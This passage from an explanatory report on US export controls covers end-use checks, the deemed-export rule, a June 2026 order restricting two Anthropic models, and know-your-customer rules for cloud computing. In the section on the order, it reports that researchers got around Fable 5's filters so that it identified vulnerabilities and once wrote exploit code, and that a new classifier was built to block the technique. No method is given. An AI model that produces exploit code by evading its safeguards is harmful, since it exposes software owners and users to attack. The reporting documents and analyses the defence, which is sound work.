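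Commerce rejected the 2006 findings and did not address the recommendations in its reply. It generally agreed with the Inspector General's three recommendations in 2020, including one for written procedures for choosing cases, but said it would need the customs agency's help to screen unlicensed exports. GAO found in 2025 that the same database still couldn't readily show whether officials made their visits on time. Commerce accepted the seven recommendations addressed to it in the firearms report and all four in the June 2025 report, and State accepted the five addressed to it.

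Congress has since required BIS to report each year on licence requests and end-use checks for certain listed companies, starting in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025).

### Checking a service instead of a machine

Some of these weaknesses would also affect checks on an AI model's customers. A watchlist can omit a frontier developer's new subsidiary, just as the audited watchlist omitted 147 known offenders. A reviewer without the right expertise can't distinguish a medical training run from a frontier one, just as agents untrained in electronics struggled to judge the equipment they inspected. A provider that checks its own paying customers has a conflict of interest like the trade officers'. A check on a reseller may establish no more than a check on a freight forwarder.

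Software can scan every request, so a shortage of staff need not limit coverage to a few per cent. It would instead limit investigations, because people still have to examine the requests that the software flags.

The host country's consent matters less when a model runs on the provider's own servers. The provider can read its logs without China's permission, although it may still need someone to visit an address to confirm who a customer is. Inspectors checking chips in a foreign data centre would need the same access that China refused before 1998.

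The finding about location and use applies least to AI models, because a provider's logs cover the whole period of use and not just the day of a visit. However, the logs don't show what the customer did with the answers.

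## Deemed exports: controlling knowledge by nationality

The US deemed-export rule controls who may learn certain things, because an inspector can sometimes find a diverted computer but can't find out what an engineer remembers of a design. The rule sorts people by nationality, which they can document, rather than by what they intend to do with the knowledge. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models sorted users in a similar way.

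### What counts as an export

The EAR define technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. According to GAO, a company or university releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. A factory tour or a conversation can therefore be an export. The rule also covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run, so a foreign engineer might need a licence to read a program but not to run it.

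The release needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British, and so does an Indian who becomes a British citizen but keeps Indian citizenship. If someone's status is unclear, BIS decides which country the person has stronger ties to.

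The rule covers tourists, students and diplomats, but exempts US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. The table applies it to hypothetical source code that needs a licence for China and Iran but not for Canada or Britain.

| Person in the US who is shown the code | Country the code is treated as going to | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | China | Yes |
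| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | No |
| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian | Canada | No |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain | Britain | No |
| Iranian citizen with US asylum | None | No |
| US citizen secretly working for China | None | No |

If the US citizen in the last row sent the code to China, that would be an ordinary illegal export. But the deemed-export rule would not have required anyone to look into this person beforehand.

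The State Department applies a stricter version of this rule to military technology. It has counted every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship, so the Canadian in the table would still count as Chinese. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended* describes a State Department proposal to stop counting former citizenship. The department wrote that, in its experience, releasing technology to someone should not automatically count as an export to a country where they were once a citizen.

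### What the rule leaves out

The rule generally doesn't apply to published information or to what universities teach in their courses. It also excludes the results of fundamental research, which the EAR define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

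These exclusions depend on how open the work is, regardless of how dangerous it is. A laboratory can discuss a worrying result with students of any nationality if it intends to publish it, but may need a licence to show one of them a sponsor's mundane trade secret. This protects ordinary science and spares officials from judging the purpose of every experiment. However, some of the officials GAO interviewed were increasingly concerned about the theft of information that the rules don't cover.

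The government also excluded certain deemed exports when it tightened controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. A US company could therefore show a Chinese engineer in California chip technology that it would need a licence to send to Shanghai. The Commerce Department's Inspector General thought BIS could do more to reduce the risk of unauthorised releases.

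### A doctoral student and a sponsor's source code

Suppose a US university laboratory is improving thermal cameras for a company. The company has supplied its source code, which needs a licence for export to China, and doesn't let the laboratory publish it. A doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa joins the project.

Because of the company's restriction, the exclusion for fundamental research doesn't cover the code. Until the university has a licence, the professor can't open the code on a shared screen or explain the controlled parts to the student. The student can still attend lectures on thermal imaging and read published papers about it.

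BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) requires the university to submit a separate application for each student. The application must include the student's passport, visa and a résumé that explains any gaps and lists all military service, including compulsory service. The university must also describe how the laboratory will keep the code from other foreign staff who have no permission to see it.

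The application has to state a specific end use. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not enough, so the university would have to explain which part of the camera the student will work on and how the code will help. BIS therefore considers use, but only after nationality has triggered the requirement for a licence.

BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. The student must promise in writing not to pass on the code without whatever authorisation the EAR require. Once a year, the university reports any change in the student's immigration status or employment.

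If the student leaves, the university tells BIS and, if it knows, says whether the new employer is in the United States or abroad. BIS then ends the reporting requirement. The promise still applies after the student takes the knowledge elsewhere, but the regular reports cover only the years when the professor can supervise the student.

### How many licences?

The public record on deemed exports is patchy. The *Bureau of Industry and Security Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* counts 1,016 deemed-export cases, about 9% of all the licence applications BIS reviewed that year, down from 1,026 the year before. Most involved technology controlled only for national security reasons, such as semiconductor manufacturing, telecommunications and computers. BIS suggested that the small fall was probably due to companies hiring fewer foreign nationals in a weak economy.

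Chinese nationals accounted for roughly three in ten of all deemed-export cases in 2002. BIS approved 777 licences of all kinds for China that year, and 40% of them, or about 310, were deemed exports. The share would be higher if BIS also refused or returned some applications for Chinese nationals.

BIS's *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists separate statistics on deemed export licences for 2014 to 2021. The licensing summaries in its *FY 2022 Annual Report* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* don't separate these licences from others, which makes it harder to see how the rule works now.

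Still, licence applications can cover only a small share of foreign students and scholars in a given year. The United States issued more than 2 million student and exchange visas in 2019, according to GAO. BIS processed roughly 34,200 licence applications of every kind that year, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). Even if every application had been for a different student or scholar, fewer than 2% of them would have been covered. Either the exclusions work well or universities are failing to apply for licences they need, and we can't tell which from these totals.

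BIS denied only 2% of all applications in fiscal year 2023, but *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that firms rarely apply when they expect a refusal. An employer that expects trouble getting a licence for a Chinese engineer may hire someone else or keep the engineer away from the controlled work.

### The Advisory Committee's criticism

In 2005, BIS asked for comments on possible changes to the rule (*Bureau of Industry and Security Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2005*). The Commerce Department then set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007, the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it.

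The committee wanted the government to control fewer technologies but protect them more strictly, and to make licensing easier for organisations with good safeguards. It also thought that a person's most recent citizenship was not enough evidence of their loyalties, and suggested considering other ties, such as earlier residence and past activities.

A shorter list would reduce the number of people who need a licence, but officials would have to decide which technologies no longer matter. Looking at more of a person's ties might improve the predictions, but it would mean investigating people who currently need no licence, such as the former Chinese citizen in the table. BIS has kept most recent citizenship or residency as its test.

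### The conviction of John Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing controlled knowledge is that of John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on a US Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted technical data, and took project material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

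Prosecutors brought the case under the State Department's rules on military technology, so it is weak evidence of how often people break the Commerce Department's version. But it does show that giving access is enough to break the law. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either of Roth's students had passed anything to a foreign government.

Prosecutors did have to prove that Roth had acted wilfully. The university's export control officer had warned him that the project was restricted, which made this much easier. As in the IBM case, the government could show what the defendant knew. A professor who casually explains a controlled method to a student, without having been warned and without leaving a written record, would be much harder to convict or even to discover.

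### Looking for universities at risk

In June 2022, GAO reported on how the government chooses which universities to warn. Its auditors reviewed laws and agency data, and interviewed officials in Washington and at 15 field offices, five each from BIS's enforcement arm, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which also investigates export violations. GAO chose these offices partly because they were near research universities, so their answers don't necessarily represent other offices.

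Officials in 14 of the 15 offices said they visited universities to explain the threats and encourage staff to report suspicious requests. In fiscal years 2016 to 2020, BIS agents made 68 such visits and ICE agents made 186. The FBI couldn't say how many it had made.

BIS had not identified any risk factors to help its offices choose universities, and officials in three of its five offices said they lacked the staff or tools to analyse the available data. ICE had ranked about 150 universities by only one factor and had not shared the ranking with all its offices. The FBI had sent data, also based on one factor, to all 56 of its field offices. The public version of the report omits both factors because officials considered them sensitive.

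GAO made eight recommendations, and the agencies agreed to all of them. In six of them, GAO recommended that the three agencies each consider which risk factors to use and review those factors periodically. The other two were for BIS and ICE to share their analyses with their field offices.

In 2006, GAO had already recommended that the Commerce Department use information about technology and foreign student populations to assess how much university research might fall under export controls. Commerce responded by citing a 2007 outreach plan and the advisory committee. After the 2022 report, Commerce assigned a special agent to each of 20 universities whose research put them at higher risk, and it expanded the program to 29 universities by the end of fiscal year 2023.

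Like the audits of end-use checks, this one examined how agencies work, not how much controlled knowledge leaves universities.

### The cost to employers and researchers

An employer who needs a deemed-export licence for a new hire has to wait for it before giving them the controlled part of the job. Across all licence types, BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. BIS attributes part of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown.

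Many companies also doubt that BIS keeps to its own timelines. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30% of respondents thought BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% who said the same of other export control agencies. The council represents companies that do business with China, so it has an interest in faster licensing. The question covered licensing in general, so the answers don't show how often the deemed-export rule delays hiring.

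For universities, the greater harm may be lost collaboration. GAO cites a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. The study found that research with foreign students and scholars was critical to US leadership in science, and that foreign students met a demand for talent that would otherwise go unfilled. It covered research security in general, so it doesn't show how much collaboration the deemed-export rule prevents.

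### Can nationality stand in for intention?

The best argument for the rule is that the government cannot take knowledge back once someone has it. If officials wait for evidence that the doctoral student means to misuse the source code, the student may already know the code. On this view, nationality only determines whose case officials review before the release. They can then judge the individual, and approve the student if the risk is acceptable.

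Nationality can also matter when a person's intentions are innocent. GAO cites a US intelligence assessment that Chinese law requires all Chinese entities to share technology and information with the military and security services. A student who plans an ordinary career could join a company in China and come under pressure years later to share what they learned, and even a perfect test of their present intentions would not detect that risk.

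But the rule is a poor match for that danger too. A green card holder with close family in China might face the same pressure, yet the rule requires no licence for them. It also doesn't cover US citizens who act for another government, whether for money or out of conviction. A foreign intelligence service that understands the rule has a reason to recruit people who are exempt.

Nationality can be a sign of risk and still be a poor predictor of who will pass technology on. Suppose 50,000 researchers work with controlled technology, and 10,000 of them need a licence because of their nationality. One in 1,000 of the researchers who need a licence would pass the technology on, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest.

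| Group (hypothetical) | Researchers | Would pass technology on | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| No licence needed | 40,000 | 4 | 39,996 |

Researchers in the first group are ten times as likely to pass the technology on, yet 99.9% of them would never do so. The rule also misses four of the 14 researchers who would. If officials refused 2% of the first group and somehow identified all ten who would pass the technology on, 190 of the 200 people they refused would still be harmless.

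The case for the rule therefore depends on how well officials judge individuals after selecting them by nationality. GAO's 2022 report lists ten possible signs of risk, including funding from a foreign organisation of concern and research in a sensitive field. Citizenship of a country of concern is only one of the ten. BIS already collects some of this information in licence applications, but only from people who must apply because of their nationality.

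## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The episode is a rough natural experiment in government restriction of a model already in public use, based on who its users are.

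### From release to recall

The dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a way around the models' safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m., to take down both models, and was told no details of the threat.

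Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, so the licence requirement applied at once. The requirement covered foreign nationals in every country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. DW cites a source who put the number of organisations at more than 100, and adds that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on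 both models.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | What Anthropic had to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, with filters | Selected cyberdefence partners | Whether a request was dangerous; who the partners were |
| The order as written | Anyone except unlicensed foreign nationals | Partners' staff, with the same exception | Each user's nationality |
| 12–26 June in practice | No customers | No customers | Nothing |
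| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved organisations | Whether an organisation was on the list |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter cybersecurity filter | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion | The same as at launch |

### What Amazon's report contained

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. This worried officials because Fable 5 differs only in its safeguards from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

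Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass fell far short of that. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a method that works on easy tasks might also work on harder ones that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no such abilities, but it had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and got access to the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

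The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre could have believed this and still considered the remaining risk too high, since even a small weakness in the safeguards matters if the model is dangerous enough.

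Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Anthropic in effect widened its existing safety margin. The dispute over nationality therefore ended with a stricter filter on use, which inconveniences programmers of every nationality.

### Checking nationality in an evening

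To apply the order as written, Anthropic would have had to block a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio while continuing to serve a US citizen in Mumbai. Filtering by location would have misclassified both users. R Street Institute, a US think tank, points out that customers could open an account without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. The order also did not prevent a US citizen from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

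R Street goes too far in concluding that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that the order was impossible to comply with. Anthropic could presumably have identified its foreign employees from its own personnel records. The letter of 26 June also required a check on each organisation instead of on millions of individuals, and Anthropic could begin restoring access to Mythos 5. An approved company's foreign staff could use the model without Anthropic checking their passports, although Anthropic then had to rely on the company to control who used its account.

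A government that announced a nationality rule months in advance might get a very different result. Anthropic could ask users for identity documents, keep serving those who passed and give the rest a weaker model. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The June episode doesn't show how many customers would hand over a passport or how many forged passports would get through. It also provides no evidence on evasion, because users had no reason to pose as Americans when Americans had lost access too.

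### Who lost access

Some customers lost access because the order excluded them, and others because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from people the order excluded. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had both types of user. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had checked nationality perfectly. Its American staff lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check their nationality.

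Legion sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking a court order has reason to describe its losses this way, and other models remained available. But the example shows how a rule about foreigners can disrupt an American business.

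The order also cut off foreign organisations that were trying to make AI safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU was offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Foreign companies using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also had to stop. If attackers could find the same flaws with other models, the shutdown may have hurt defenders more than attackers.

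Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost, or evidence that the order prevented an attack. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order's main additional effect was on people from other countries. An adversary who had evaded Anthropic's checks would also have lost access during the shutdown, but could have used another model for the tasks in Amazon's report.

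### What section 4817 allows

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, one on emerging technology and one on military intelligence. The first is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 export control law. According to the text published by FindLaw, the President leads a process in which several departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period. It must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would stop it from spreading.

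The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies that the process has identified, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved is-informed letters for emerging technology, but apparently only for technologies that the departments had already identified.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions about the order's legal basis, the evidence for it and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review because is-informed letters don't require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't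 explain how the department satisfied section 4817.

The government could argue that interim controls are meant for emergencies, when there is no time to finish the process. But the word "interim" doesn't require that reading, because an interim control could also cover the months between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation.

Section 4817 also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries already face restrictions and the likely end uses and end users. The rule treats Canadians and Russians alike, so there is little sign that the Secretary did this. The Secretary may not use the section to control anything covered by the sanctions-law exemption for "informational materials", and Legion argues that this exemption applies to Fable 5.

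### The military-intelligence rule

The other provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is an end-use rule. Under it, the bureau can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain there which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

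Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites the models' reported hacking abilities as public evidence of the risk. However, the law firm knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. The government could reply that access can be diverted through third parties, so a rule limited to Chinese and Russian users would miss an agent using a Canadian account. But the agent could also use an American's account, which the order did not restrict.

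Applying for licences would probably not have helped ordinary foreign customers. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, and the relief on 26 June came through another letter from Lutnick.

### Is an answer a "release" of technology?

Both provisions matter only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Suppose a Canadian developer in Vancouver asks Fable 5 to correct a payroll program. Anthropic keeps the model's weights, and only the text of the answer reaches Canada. If the developer is visiting Seattle, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code.

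In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on any access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees who have access to them, and Rozenshtein warns that these could include researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

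A control on access has much weaker support. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies rely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that a release has to reveal the technology and potential access isn't enough. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

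The government's best reply is that access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain if a foreign laboratory can train a copy on millions of the model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation proved a far more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to recover source code.

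The government could instead argue that some individual answers are technology. The EAR's definition might cover an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, and sending that answer is clearly a release. The corrected payroll program would still fall outside the definition. Rozenshtein explains that to justify banning all access on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review also notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention individual answers.

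In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

### Could a letter replace a listing?

An is-informed letter can add a licence requirement to an item already subject to the EAR, but the military-intelligence rule doesn't let BIS use one to bring something else under the EAR. When BIS sent such letters to Nvidia, there was no serious doubt that a chip was an item or that shipping it was an export. The main legal questions about Fable 5 were whether it was an item and whether any export was involved.

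The control list once had a single entry for AI model weights, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025. According to JD Supra, it covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It didn't cover models' answers, so it would not have restricted ordinary users of Fable 5. By June 2026, BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not rescinded it, although Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe it as already rescinded by then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal removal of 4E091 to 19 November 2026.

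With a listing, every developer can see which models are restricted. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 holding category to publish technical thresholds for models that concern it. A private letter is faster and lets the government act on a danger nobody foresaw, but developers have to guess which abilities or safeguards would trigger one.

Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the government may not have to defend its reading of the law.

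### The case for acting first

Rozenshtein criticizes the process but considers the legal authority plausible. He also reports the government's side, as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and officials used export controls as a last resort.

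The argument for speed is strong. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late. But a mistaken shutdown is mostly reversible, and this shutdown lasted less than three weeks. An official who had just heard from six companies about a model with unusual hacking abilities might reasonably have wanted it offline while experts examined the evidence.

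Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests on weaker models are a strong objection to the order if the government was worried about added danger. If the government was worried about the ability itself, the tests are irrelevant, but it should have restricted the other models too.

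An administration official told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar set by Mythos. Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI was free to proceed and expand its partnerships abroad while Anthropic's models stayed offline. The comparison makes it harder to explain the order by capability alone, although one benchmark doesn't prove that two models are equally dangerous. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, which gave critics another explanation for the order.

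Even if the danger was real, the order had the same gap as the deemed-export rule. As written, the order would have let a criminal with US citizenship keep using the bypass. Export law gave Commerce no obvious power over domestic users, and the shutdown covered them only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

### Voluntary review and approved customers

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models. It lets developers share a model with the government for up to 30 days before release, and agencies were to develop a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the framework covers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims authority to require licences or advance clearance.

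OpenAI was the next company to limit a release. In late June, at the administration's request, it offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI objected that this type of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to The Journal. The limits were gone by 8 July. A White House official disputed that the government had approved the release, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, 2026).

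Nine days later, CNBC reported the opposite. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had previously chosen the partners for their restricted cybersecurity programmes, but under a programme called Gold Eagle they now needed government approval for their lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

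The denial may be legally accurate, since the executive order doesn't require anyone's permission. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening had good reason to let the government choose its customers.

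## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

A developer that can't buy enough AI chips can rent them by the hour, often from a data centre in a country where the owner bought them lawfully. For years, US export controls did not restrict such rentals. Since 2023, researchers and officials have tried to close this gap by making the companies that rent out computing power check their customers. The most far-reaching US rule of this kind took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents.

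### Borrowing a rule from banks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as banks check theirs.

The government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology changed, so that the rules would not affect students and ordinary companies. Providers would verify the identity of each customer above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They could also refuse service. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than limiting chip sales, because a provider controls how much computing power a customer gets and can suspend access at any time.

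Know-your-customer rules largely spare providers from having to infer a customer's purpose from a request, because providers can apply the threshold using billing records alone. But a weather service and a frontier laboratory could have the same bill. The government would receive the customer's name and the amount of computing power used, and an official would still have to find out what the customer was doing with it.

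### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately owned an account. They would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. The department could have barred or set conditions on accounts held by particular people or by customers in particular countries.

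The identity checks would have applied however little computing power a customer rented, even to a Brazilian student renting one small server. They had no threshold because they came from a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who hide behind American cloud accounts. Providers would have had to ask all their customers whether they were foreign, because they have no other way to know.

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. They also doubted that the checks would stop criminals, who can use stolen identities, while honest customers would have to hand over personal documents. The reporting duty was also a problem because a provider that rents out chips often doesn't know what model a customer is training, let alone what the model will be able to do.

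The department had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The duty to report AI training had come from that order, but the identity checks came from the 2021 order, which stayed in force.

### Conditions on chips for China

Checks on remote users next appeared in a rule that relaxed export controls. From 15 January 2026, BIS would consider licences for certain chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the change covered chips below a memory bandwidth limit and below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

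To qualify, the exporter had to certify that its buyer would run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep forbidden users, such as military intelligence agencies, from using the chips remotely. The exporter also had to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company was based in one of them.

If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the conditions also covered any model that customers trained on them. The buyer needed BIS's approval to transfer such a model's weights to anyone not named in the licence application. Prohibited users could not have remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

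These are the most ambitious conditions in any of the US measures, because they cover the result of the computation as well as the machine. They are also very hard to meet. A cloud provider can't stop customers from copying their own models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which anyone, including a military laboratory, can then download. The company doing the checks would also be in China, where US officials have had trouble inspecting even supercomputers.

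There is little record of how the conditions worked. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200 chips under these licences.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The January conditions applied only to exporters who wanted a licence to ship chips to China. A data centre in Malaysia or Japan could rent the same chips to a Chinese company without asking permission. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's old opinions on remote access covered rented computing power as well as software, so a data centre could serve customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

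The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would change this. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce also determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

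The bill gives the department the power to regulate remote access to controlled items, and nobody would need a licence until the department used that power. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) overstates this by describing the bill as prohibiting remote access without a licence. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk it was addressing and the likely economic effects, but it wouldn't need their approval.

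The definition also covers access on a "negligent" basis. This could let officials penalise a cloud provider that rents to a front company after careless checks, even without showing that the provider had reason to know who the customer was. The bill does not change the standard for criminal liability.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists as referred to the same committee. Neither bill has passed the Senate.

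The idea may instead become law through the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding several chip bills to it, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the package includes language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. That language may differ from the House bill's, and Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

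### The rule of November 2026

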